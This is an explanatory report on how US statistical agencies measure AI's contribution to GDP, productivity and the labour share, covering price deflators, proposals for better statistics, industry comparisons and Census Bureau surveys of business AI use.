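If ten programmers who cost a firm $150,000 each write a system in a year, BEA records $1.5 million of investment. If six programmers with $100,000 of AI tools wrote the same system in a year, BEA would record $1 million. Measured investment would be a third lower for the same software.

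Programmers' measured productivity would not change. The six programmers' value added is $1 million minus the $100,000 spent on tools, or $150,000 each, the same as before, though each now writes two-thirds more code. If the firm kept all ten programmers and gave them the same tools, they would write two-thirds more code, but recorded investment would rise only 11%. BLS leaves government out of its headline productivity figure because government output is also valued largely at cost.

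A good price index would correct the measure of real investment. If the index showed that the cost of a given amount of code had fallen by a third, real investment would stay the same, and real value added per programmer would rise by more than half. BEA's software index combines prices of packaged software with programmers' wages, adjusted for their productivity. In principle this solves the problem, but only if the adjustment keeps up with AI's effect on productivity. Economists were already arguing in 2001 that indexes based on programmers' wages mismeasured software prices.

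Spending on own-account software hasn't fallen so far. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), which publishes BEA's figures without adjusting for price changes, shows it rising from $84.3 billion in 2022 to $93.0 billion in 2023 and $97.4 billion in 2024. Growth slowed from about 10% in 2023 to 5% in 2024, but weak hiring at technology companies could explain the slowdown as well as AI could. These years are also a poor test of AI's effect, because most AI agents that can write whole programs came out later.

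Own-account software was about 0.3% of GDP in 2024, so an error that lowered it by a third would lower GDP by only about 0.1%. The error could matter more if AI leads firms to write software they used to buy, since BEA would then value that software at cost instead of at the seller's price.

### When prices fall faster than the deflator

Suppose customers spend $100 on AI in each of two years, and the price of AI of a given quality halves from the first year to the second. Real output doubles, because the same spending buys twice as much. BEA reports the full increase only if its deflator also halves. If the deflator stays flat, measured real output doesn't change, and if it falls by a quarter, measured real output rises by a third.

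Statisticians adjust for changes in quality by pricing a fixed set of characteristics. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives the example of computers, whose price in the Consumer Price Index fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. A machine with the features of a standard 2005 model would have cost that much less in 2018, but few people would have wanted one by then, and shoppers were not paying three-quarters less for the computers they bought.

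BEA adjusts the prices of packaged software for quality, and in 2023 it began using a private firm's data on cloud computing prices. It has no price index for AI. Brookings points out that software companies often add AI features to existing products without raising the price. If the deflator treats the product as unchanged, the improvement doesn't count as output.

The most detailed attempt to measure AI prices is in Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026). They used price records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, priced per million tokens. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. They sorted the models into tiers by test performance and tracked the lowest price in each tier each month. The price per token for a given level of performance fell by about 97% a year.

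That figure overstates the saving because newer models write longer answers. Responses to standard test questions have grown about 2.2 times longer each year. After adjusting for length, Korinek and McKelvey found that prices fell 94% a year, so the same money bought about 16 times as much AI a year later. They estimate that US spending on AI computing rose 142% in 2025 and that quality-adjusted AI output rose about 2,300%.

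Korinek and McKelvey describe falls of 20% to 30% a year in official price indexes as outliers, even in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors.

Their deflator probably falls too fast for use in national accounts. It follows the cheapest model in each tier, while many customers pay more for a newer or more familiar one. It also measures quality by test scores, and a model that scores twice as well may not be worth twice as much to someone who uses it to summarise emails. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond a certain level. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain.

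Even a perfect AI deflator would change GDP less than these numbers suggest, because much AI is an intermediate input. Suppose the consulting firm spends $100 on AI in each of two years and the price of AI halves in the second, but the deflator stays flat. In first-year prices, BEA records the AI supplier's second-year output as $100 when it is really $200. It also records the consulting firm's AI use as $100 instead of $200, which makes the firm's value added $100 too high. The errors cancel out in GDP, but they understate the AI supplier's productivity and overstate the consulting firm's.

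The errors don't cancel when the buyer is a household, the government or a foreign customer. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four in 2025 if all the quality gains in AI had passed through to final products. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that mismeasurement is already having a large effect on the headline figures.

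Deflators can also understate price increases. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that demand for data centres has pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. If BEA's price index misses part of such an increase, BEA will overstate real investment. For imported equipment, an equal error in import prices would offset the effect on real GDP.

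Deflators have no effect on the labour share, because BLS measures both pay and output in current dollars. But real pay depends on consumer prices. If the Consumer Price Index misses improvements in AI that households pay for, real pay figures understate how much workers can buy with their wages. Households spend so little of their budgets on AI that the error is probably small for now.

### Free AI and gains that nobody sells

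Several leading chatbots have free versions. The accounts record sales, so free use adds nothing to consumer spending. If someone uses a free chatbot instead of paying a tax adviser $200, GDP falls by $200 unless they spend the money on something else.

Free AI also raises the measured labour share a little. Suppose a company pays staff $60 and a cloud provider $100 to run a free chatbot. The chatbot brings in no sales, so the company's value added is minus $100. If the cloud provider buys no inputs, its value added is plus $100. The two cancel out, so GDP doesn't change, but workers' pay rises by $60.

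Whether GDP should count free consumer use of AI depends on what GDP is used for. It measures production for the market and has always left out most unpaid work at home, so it excludes a free chatbot's help with a child's homework, just as it excludes a parent's. This omission makes GDP a less complete guide to living standards. It makes more sense when comparing productivity with pay, because neither the output nor the benefit arises at work.

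Economists had a similar debate about free internet services. Korinek and McKelvey accept the conclusion of studies from 2016 and 2017 that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. They argue that AI could be different because it might replace human labour. People needed time to use the internet to benefit from it, whereas an AI system can work unattended. This is a reason to improve the statistics, but it isn't evidence that they are already very inaccurate.

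Firms also don't charge for some of the gains from using AI. If AI helps a law firm write better contracts for the same fee, the firm's recorded output stays the same unless the deflator is adjusted for the improvement. Clients benefit, and their own recorded output may rise later if the better contracts save them money.

Brookings also mentions hidden downsides of AI, such as new security weaknesses, loss of privacy and harm to writers and artists whose work AI companies use without paying. A company that spends more on security because AI has made attacks easier is buying another intermediate input, which lowers its value added. Most of the harm to artists involves no transaction, so GDP overstates well-being in that respect.

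### Which way the errors push

| Source of error | Real GDP | Productivity growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms treat lasting AI work as a running cost | Too low | Too low at first, too high later | Too high |
| BEA values own-account software at cost | Too low if the price index lags | Too low if the price index lags | Too high if the software is worth more than it cost |
| The deflator misses price falls in AI sold to final users | Too low | Too low | No effect |
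| The deflator misses price falls in AI sold to businesses | No effect | Too low for AI suppliers, too high for their customers | No effect |
| Consumers use AI for free | Leaves out the benefit | Too low if free use counts as output | Slightly too high |
| Nvidia's profits on chips it sells abroad | Too low | Too low while the profits grow | BLS measure too high, income-based measure unaffected |

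An error in GDP affects its growth rate only if the error changes as a share of GDP. If GDP has been 1% too low every year for a decade, its growth rate over that decade is right. Several of these errors are probably growing as a share of GDP, because spending on AI is rising much faster than the economy.

Most of the errors make productivity growth look too low and, where they affect the labour share, make it look too high. Better statistics would therefore probably widen the measured gap between productivity and pay. The way BEA counts AI probably doesn't explain why workers appear to be falling behind, although a consumer price index that missed improvements in AI would also make real pay look too low.

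The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their directions. Of the figures here, only Epoch AI's for Nvidia directly estimates an effect on recent growth. Own-account software is too small to matter much yet. Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI work with lasting value firms now treat as a running cost.

### Proposals for better statistics

A satellite account gathers statistics on one part of the economy that is spread across the official categories, without changing GDP. BEA has made them for tourism and the digital economy, which it put at 10.0% of GDP in 2022. In the AI version that Highfill and colleagues describe, BEA would choose the relevant products, such as chips, software, computer services and research, estimate how much of each is AI, and use the supply and use tables to calculate the associated value added, jobs and pay.

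Estimating the AI part is the hard step. Trade data mix AI chips with other chips. Market research firms sell estimates, but these can be expensive, and chipmakers' annual reports may not separate American production from foreign. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research spending in 2019, and 2,590 reported some, but it hasn't asked consistently since. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) of the BEA warn in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that questions added to government surveys would take many years to produce usable data.

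BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora 2026). In late November BEA still listed them as planned. It now called them statistics on "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The latest estimates on the page for BEA's *Digital Economy* satellite account date from December 2023 and stop at 2022. Britain's Office for National Statistics is compiling its own AI account, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

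Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate "AI GDP". They imagine that every data centre and AI lab sits on an island that buys electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells AI services back. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys. For 2025, they count $164.4 billion of AI services and $109.6 billion of computing for training models. Subtracting $23.2 billion for power and labour leaves $250.7 billion, less than 1% of US GDP.

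The total rests on rough assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of all AI computing goes to training and that AI services bring in 1.5 times what the computing behind them costs. Their method starts from computing power instead of sales, so it counts free use and covers some activity that official GDP doesn't. Adjusted for quality and measured in 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy. That figure shows how sensitive real output is to the deflator, but it isn't a believable measure of what AI was worth to its users. AI GDP also can't show how workers are doing, because it subtracts human labour as an import.

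Brookings proposes starting with a quick measure of AI use and reforming the national accounts later. AI companies already count the tokens their customers use. Under the proposal, they would report totals by industry and region, without identifying customers, in a common unit that allows for differences between models. BEA would then separate AI equipment and AI services from broader categories, and statisticians would collect data on which tasks people do with AI and how much time it saves at home.

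The token index could quickly show that law firms, for example, had started using much more AI, which surveys of whether firms use AI at all would miss. But it would measure an input, and token counts can rise without anyone getting more done, since answers to the same questions have been getting longer each year. The index would also depend on AI companies agreeing to share their data.

Changes to how GDP itself is measured will probably come through the System of National Accounts, the United Nations' rulebook for measuring economies. According to Coyle and Poquiz's *Making AI Count*, the 2025 edition makes AI a distinct asset, but valuing AI investment, inputs and outputs remains difficult. BEA's economists wrote in January 2025 that they did not see AI itself as a type of asset, only as something that leads firms to invest in software, research and equipment. Under the new rules, BEA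 would have to show separately the AI spending that it now includes in software. That would make AI easier to see in the accounts, but it would raise GDP only where BEA now treats the spending as a running cost.

The new rules would also close the Nvidia gap by counting chips that Nvidia sells abroad as American exports. The previous rules already implied this treatment. Taiwan follows them but BEA does not, so Nvidia's profits currently appear in neither country's GDP. BEA did not adopt the treatment because it lacked data and because critics objected that counting goods made overseas as American exports would undermine efforts to promote manufacturing at home. Epoch AI suggests counting the profits as exports of intellectual property, which would avoid that objection but depart from the international rules. The last time the rules changed, BEA took five years to apply them.

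The simplest proposal is to ask firms what they spend on software and AI. The Census Bureau proposed dropping questions about software from its main annual survey of businesses, starting with survey year 2025, to reduce the burden on firms. In *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, urged the bureau to keep one question on total software spending and add one on AI. The AI question would cover subscriptions, usage fees and the cost of AI that firms build themselves, whether or not they treat it as an asset. Firms may struggle to answer as AI becomes part of ordinary software, so the foundation suggested testing the wording first.

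| Proposal | What it would add | Would it change GDP? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA satellite account | Value added, jobs and pay in AI production | No | Depends on private data and takes years to build |
| AI GDP (Korinek and McKelvey) | Output of the AI sector, including free use | No | Relies on rough assumptions and test scores |
| Token index (Brookings) | AI use by industry and region | No | Measures an input, and AI companies must share data |
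| 2025 System of National Accounts | AI as a separate asset, and Nvidia's sales as exports | Yes | BEA may take years to apply it |
| Questions about AI spending | What firms pay for AI | Not by itself | Firms may not be able to separate AI from other software |

The spending questions look most useful for finding out whether gains from AI reach workers. The Census Bureau could match the answers to the same firms' payrolls and sales, and researchers could check whether firms that spend more on AI later produce more per worker and pay their workers more. A satellite account would show how much of the money made from producing AI goes to people who work in the industry, but it wouldn't cover the far larger number of workers whose employers only use AI.

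## How much of recent productivity growth can be traced to AI

Economists who have looked for AI's contribution to recent US productivity growth have found only a small one. Most of them use growth accounting, which can split growth in either total output or output per hour into contributions from labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP). When total output is split, labour contributes through extra hours and changes in the make-up of the workforce, and capital contributes through the use firms get from everything they own, old and new.

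Building AI and using it affect output and productivity differently. A data centre adds to GDP while a construction company is building it, even if nobody ever uses it. If the company hires 10% more people to build 10% more, output per hour doesn't change. Using AI raises productivity if it lets people produce more per hour, which can happen in firms that have never invested in a data centre.

### Growth from building AI

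A category of spending adds its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate to GDP growth. If computers are 2% of GDP and spending on them grows 20% after inflation, they add 0.4 percentage points. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve Board staff, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They subtracted net imports of computers and parts, because imported equipment adds nothing to GDP. They scaled the trade figures down by capital goods' share of combined trade in capital and consumer goods, because trade data don't separate servers for businesses from laptops for households.

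The method reported by Axios (2026) gives a net contribution of 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports. That is about a third of the quarter's 2.1% growth. The net contribution was only 0.14 points a quarter earlier, when imports rose more. These figures measure AI only loosely, because they include power facilities that serve factories and all software, even payroll programs, but leave out the networking equipment in data centres.

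In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, to estimate how much smaller the economy would be without the AI boom. He counted only the amount by which spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This excess reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it was imported, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP produced in the US.

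Furman found that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. With the spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices, the effects were about 0.6% and 0.3 points. In FRB/US, the model he used, extra demand leads the Fed to raise interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Furman's project page, *What If?*, warns that FRB/US tends to show small responses and can understate effects. His estimate and the Fed note are also somewhat too low because they treat Nvidia's profits on servers assembled abroad as foreign output.

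Much larger figures have made headlines. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman that removed investment in data centres and information technology from GDP growth. The calculation didn't remove the imports that came with that investment, so it made the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) examines the investment boom for the St. Louis Fed. CFO Dive reports the bank's estimate that AI added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, more than technology investment added in 2000.

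| Estimate | Period | Contribution of building AI | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, on Furman's 2025 figure | First half of 2025 | Nearly all GDP growth | Removes investment but not imports |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 points of growth | Adds up AI-related investment |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points of growth | Subtracts net imports of computers |
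| Furman | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% of GDP in total | Simulates the economy without the boom |

The last row measures the level of GDP and the others measure its growth. A contribution of 0.73 percentage points at an annual rate for one quarter raises GDP by less than 0.2%. Adding up contributions also ignores what the money and workers would otherwise have done, which Furman's simulation is meant to capture.

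Even Furman's 0.6% implies only a small gain in productivity. A 0.3-point fall in unemployment means roughly 0.3% more people at work, so output per worker rose by about 0.3%. That is about 0.15 points a year over the two years or so since the boom began. If the boom also led people to work longer hours or join the labour force, the gain in output per hour was smaller. Furman's estimate excludes any productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but calls "debatable and not large".

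### Productivity from using AI

BEA and BLS publish joint accounts that cover the whole economy, including government, and split growth in each of 63 industries into contributions from labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP). BEA (2026) used them to compare 2021–2024 with earlier years.

| Contribution to annual output growth (points) | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
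| Software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Research and development | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Computers and communications equipment | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Other capital | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Total output growth | 2.28 | 2.68 |

Output grew faster after 2021 because labour contributed more, as employers rehired after the pandemic. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew slightly more slowly. Software contributed 0.10 percentage points more to growth, but computers and communications equipment contributed 0.14 points less. An economy-wide gain from AI would probably appear in the contributions of software or TFP, and their combined contribution rose by only 0.04 points.

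BLS doesn't measure AI as a separate input but counts it as part of software. In *AI and the rise of software investment*, Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond (2026) note that software investment has grown faster since 2019 than investment in research or artistic works. They suggest the rapid growth from 2021 to 2024 may be a sign of AI use. In 2022, the publishing industry, which includes software companies, more than doubled its investment in packaged software and software for its own use. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so generative AI can't explain most of the jump.

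Nine of the 11 industries that BEA classes as AI-intensive, including computer systems design, data processing and film, had faster TFP growth than the whole economy in 2021–2024. BEA does not claim that AI caused the faster growth.

*Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (FRED Blog, St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. The sector includes software and internet companies, some of which make AI, so its fast growth may come from selling AI as well as using it. Carollo and colleagues estimate that the companies behind AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The information sector's contribution to economy-wide total factor productivity growth did not rise in the joint accounts, which end in 2024.

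### BEA's comparison of industries

The most direct official test comes from Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. They compared 11 AI-intensive industries with 50 others, before and after 2022, using difference-in-differences:

*y = industry effect + year effect + β × (AI-intensive industry, in 2022 or 2023) + error*

Here *y* is an outcome such as TFP growth. The industry effect accounts for industries that always grow faster, and the year effect for changes common to all industries. β is how much more the outcome changed in AI-intensive industries than in others.

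*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) applies the same method to prices and costs. The table gives average annual figures from both papers for 1998–2021 and 2022–2023. The labour share here is labour's share of an industry's total sales, including the part spent on inputs.

| Outcome | AI-intensive industries, before → after | Other industries, before → after | β (standard error) |
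|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, % | 0.7 → 2.0 | 0.5 → −0.4 | +2.1 (0.6) |
| Labour productivity growth, % | 2.9 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 0.0 | +1.3 (0.7) |
| Labour's contribution to output growth, points | 0.7 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.9 | −0.8 (0.2) |
| Output price growth, % | 1.2 → 2.3 | 2.2 → 5.6 | −2.3 (0.6) |
| Change in labour share, points | −0.1 → −0.9 | −0.1 → +0.2 | −1.1 (0.4) |

On these estimates, AI-intensive industries became more productive, used less labour and raised their prices less, relative to other industries. But labour productivity in AI-intensive industries grew at almost the same rate as before, so nearly all of the 1.3-point estimate comes from the slowdown in the other industries. Likewise, labour's contribution didn't fall in AI-intensive industries, but rose much more in the others.

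These comparisons show the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it, which is hard to believe for 2022 and 2023. Restaurants and hotels were still rehiring, and a surge in energy and food prices affected farms and factories more than law firms. Either of these would produce similar gaps without AI.

The measure of AI use is also weak. Highfill and Samuels classified industries using a Census survey covering 2020–2022, mostly before ChatGPT. A firm counted as a user even if it had only tested AI. A sector needed only about 7% of its firms to be users to reach the top group, and a quarter of all firms didn't know whether they used AI. If users produced a fifth of an industry's output, their TFP would have had to grow about 10 points a year faster than other firms' to raise the industry's TFP growth by 2.1 points. Gains that large are implausible for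 the AI of 2022.

Highfill and Samuels also tried grouping industries by their AI use in 2018. The estimates fell to 0.9 points for TFP and 0.55 for labour productivity, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The results for labour input and prices held up. They call their findings preliminary and say that data on what each industry spends on AI would allow a more direct test.

The labour share result matters most for workers. About 0.8 of the 1.1 points come from a faster fall within the AI-intensive industries, and the slowdown elsewhere explains less. But this is a change over two years in 11 industries, and Highfill and Samuels found no significant difference in the level of the labour share. They add that firms might be temporarily holding down pay to cover the cost of AI, which would look the same in these data as AI replacing workers.

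*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a BEA paper from July 2026, found no consistent match between early adopters' reasons for adopting AI and later outcomes in their industries, according to TechInformed. If firms were getting what they wanted from AI, the two should match.

### Other explanations for the gains

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues in Roytburg (2026), *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and firms' caution about hiring after overhiring in the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in a few large companies. In the 1990s, cheaper software eventually spread the gains more widely and wages followed, but Daco sees no guarantee that AI will do the same.

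Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, points to heavier use of equipment that firms already own as an explanation for the recent growth. According to Axios, he found that total factor productivity had barely changed while labour productivity rose 2.5% in a year. Factories were running for longer, hotels were fuller and servers were busier. Many of those servers may be running AI, however, so they are a weak example for his argument. He also found that industries with high AI adoption already had faster productivity growth before the pandemic. Soto and colleagues similarly found that industries more exposed to AI have grown faster, but the gap has been fairly steady over time. Tedeschi does think AI accounts for some of the growth.

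Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives hiring a larger role in recent productivity growth. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021, and have since let their workforces shrink relative to output. Output has grown about as fast since 2022 as it did in 2013–2019, but annual growth in labour input has been about 1.3 percentage points lower. In the internet boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year from its usual 3%.

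Luck tested this across industries. Those that had kept the most extra workers through 2021 slowed their growth in hours the most after 2022. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, predicted which industries slowed their growth in hours or where productivity growth sped up. This is better evidence than the timing of the boom alone, because it tests whether a rival explanation predicts which industries changed. But the industry productivity data end in 2024, and finding no link with AI exposure by then can't rule out gains inside individual firms.

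Luck finds that labour input slowed, but in the joint accounts labour contributed more after 2021. The results differ mainly because they compare different periods. BEA's later period begins with the rehiring of 2022, and its earlier one includes the Great Recession and the pandemic. Luck compares recent years with 2013–2019, when hiring was steady.

Luck also cites the San Francisco Fed's estimate that TFP, adjusted for how hard staff and equipment were worked, grew just 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. If that is right, almost none of the year's productivity growth came from better technology or methods. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far, and that the pickup mostly predates generative AI.

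The third-quarter figures, published after all of this work, change little. Productivity grew 2.4% over the year, about the same as in the first quarter. Output rose in the third quarter while hours stayed flat, which is closer to the 1990s pattern than what Luck describes, but that is only one quarter. Luck's explanation, over-hiring in 2021, will also become a poor one if productivity keeps growing this fast for several more years, because a firm can shed its spare workers only once.

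### The productivity J-curve

Weak measured gains may also come from the J-curve, the dip and rebound in measured productivity that occurs because the accounts don't treat firms' preparations for AI as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out the idea in a 2021 paper, which Soto and colleagues cite as a reason why gains can lag investment by years. The accounts miss the preparation twice, first as something firms produce and later as something they use:

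*measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − contribution of growth in uncounted investment + contribution of growth in uncounted capital*

Suppose an economy with an output of $100 raises its uncounted work on AI from $1 to $2 in a year. Measured growth is then about 1 point too low, because it misses the extra $1. If the work stays at $2 a year, that error disappears, but the systems, skills and habits it creates keep building up. If these earn 15% a year, each year's $2 of work adds 30 cents to annual output, which the accounts count as TFP growth. Measured growth is then 0.3 points too high, ignoring wear and growth in the rest of the economy.

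Under the J-curve, measured productivity growth therefore understates actual growth only while uncounted investment is growing faster than the economy. For the gap to be half a point a year, that investment would have to rise each year by about 0.5% of business output, or roughly $120 billion. That equals about 1% of working time, valued at workers' pay. The average employee would have to spend about 24 minutes a week more than before on preparing for AI in the first year, 48 in the second and so on. That is possible for a few years of rapid adoption, but not for much longer.

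Computers are the usual precedent for AI. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that their effect on productivity did not show up in the statistics, and Highfill and Samuels note that it took about 13 years for economists to agree that information technology had contributed significantly to growth. They attributed this contribution mostly to producing computers and investing in them. Producing information technology was the main source of total factor productivity growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, and economists found limited evidence of wider gains from using it. This history is better evidence for a delay than for large hidden gains from use that will appear later.

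There is some evidence of a J-curve for AI itself. A 2025 study by McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, cited in Ron Jarmin's Census Bureau presentation *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, found one among American manufacturers adopting AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI has the features of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to other inventions, and that such technologies take a long time to absorb. The National Academies also said in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) that a minimal effect on aggregate productivity was to be expected while adoption was low.

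The J-curve explains how AI could be raising productivity without showing up in TFP. It can't explain why measured productivity is growing quickly now, because firms in the preparation stage should look less productive than they are. Some early adopters may already be past that stage, while others are just starting. Low measured gains alone aren't evidence for a J-curve, because they would also occur if AI hadn't done much yet.

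Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether the productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI widens. That would be a better sign of AI's effect than a rise in the national average, which can also come from rehiring, busier factories or a single strong quarter. But productivity was already growing faster in information and professional services than in construction and hotels before generative AI, so the gap would have to widen by more than that earlier trend implies to point to AI.

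## Business surveys of AI use

To test whether AI raises productivity or pay, economists need to know which businesses use it. BEA's comparison of industries relied on a survey that mostly predates ChatGPT. Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a short questionnaire that also covers sales, staffing and prices. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American businesses with employees said they had used AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates each survey.

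Estimates of business AI use in late 2025 range from 18% to 78%. The surveys differ in whom they ask, what they count as using AI, and whether they give larger businesses more weight.

### How the Census Bureau asks

Each year the Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses, excluding farms, government bodies, religious organisations and a few other groups. It splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business hears from it every 12 weeks for a year (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). The survey is voluntary and takes about nine minutes.

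The Bureau samples the same percentage of businesses from each combination of industry and state, so most businesses in its sample are tiny, as most American businesses are. A typical survey in late 2025 drew about 20,000 replies, and only 2.2% of them, or roughly 440, came from businesses with 250 or more employees, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. Businesses of that size employ more than half of American workers.

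About 10% of the businesses surveyed replied between November 2025 and February 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Census Bureau economists and their co-authors. To adjust for the missing 90%, the Bureau groups businesses by state, industry and size, and gives more weight to replies from the groups that answer least. But its top size class is 20 or more employees, so a firm with 25 staff can stand in for one with 25,000. The adjustment also can't correct for differences between the businesses in a group that reply and those that don't. If firms that use AI are more likely to fill in an online form, the published rate of AI use is too high, and nobody has measured whether they are. The Bureau's published margins of error cover only chance variation in sampling.

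The Census Bureau's question about AI use covers only the previous two weeks, so an accountant who uses AI once a year to prepare tax returns will usually answer no. The Bureau defines AI broadly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* lists predictive analytics and data analytics as examples, so a shop that uses software to forecast its sales could answer yes. The Bureau contacts businesses by tax identification number, so a company with several numbers may receive several invitations. Each reply should cover only the part of the company named in the invitation.

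Businesses can also answer "do not know", and 10–11% did so in late 2025. The Bureau includes these answers in the total when it calculates percentages, which lowers the AI use rate. With 18% answering yes, the rate among businesses that gave a definite answer was about 20%. If every business that answered "do not know" was using AI, the true rate would have been about 28%.

### Two changes of wording

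Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose this phrase to capture substantial use and exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. By that definition, the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. The first figure comes from *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), and the second from Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank.

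The government shutdown then stopped the survey for six weeks. When it resumed on 17 November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI use "in any of its business functions". The first rate under the new wording was 17.3%.

Very little of that seven-point jump can be new adoption. Under the old question, the rate had risen 3.9 points over the previous year, a pace that would have added about 0.7 points between September and mid-November. The rate rose faster under the new question, from 17.3% to 24.6% in the 46 weeks to early October 2026, but even that pace would have added only about 1.3 points in two months. The other six or so points came from businesses that were already using AI for marketing, bookkeeping or other work that the old question left out.

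The size of the jump varied by industry. Allen found that reported use rose 7.5 percentage points (159%) in manufacturing and 10.6 points (47%) in professional services. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce its service, so many such firms would have said yes to either question. A furniture factory is more likely to use AI in its sales office than on the production line.

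Joining the two series into one overstates growth. The published rate was 6.6 times as high in early October 2026 as in September 2023, but it rose by a factor of about 2.7 under the old wording and 1.4 under the new, or about 3.8 combined. The combined figure assumes that use in producing goods and services grew as fast as use elsewhere in the business.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 to comply with the September executive order on "super intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives the new text, which asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains in brackets that this is the new name for AI. The examples also changed, from technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to uses such as data analysis, marketing and customer service.

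The new name could easily confuse people. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so a plumber who uses a chatbot might reasonably doubt that it counts. But the longer list of everyday uses could remind people of uses they had forgotten and raise the rate.

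So far, the share answering yes shows no obvious break since the name changed. It was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Comparing each panel with its own previous answers is fairer, because panels differ. The first panel to see the new name rose 2.4 points over 12 weeks, from 21.8% to 24.2%, and the next rose 2.6 points, from 22.4% to 25.0%. In the four surveys before the change, the 12-week rises ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 points.

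International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses that say they don't know has risen to 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. On that figure, about 29% of the businesses that gave a definite answer use AI.

### Counting firms or counting jobs

If 25% of businesses use AI, those businesses could employ few workers or most of them, depending on how large they are.

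Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms and 10,000 jobs. Small firms make up 95% of firms and have 30% of the jobs, and 20% of them use AI. Large firms make up the other 5% and have 70% of the jobs, and 60% of them use AI. If each firm counts equally, the rate of AI use is 22%, because 190 small firms and 30 large ones use it. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees. If the firms that use AI are the same size on average as others in their group, the small ones have 600 jobs and the large ones 4,200, so the employment-weighted rate is 48%.

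The two rates can also grow at very different speeds.

| In the invented economy | Rate by firm | Employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 22% | 48% |
| Use among small firms doubles to 40% | 41% | 54% |
| Every large firm uses AI, small firms don't change | 24% | 76% |

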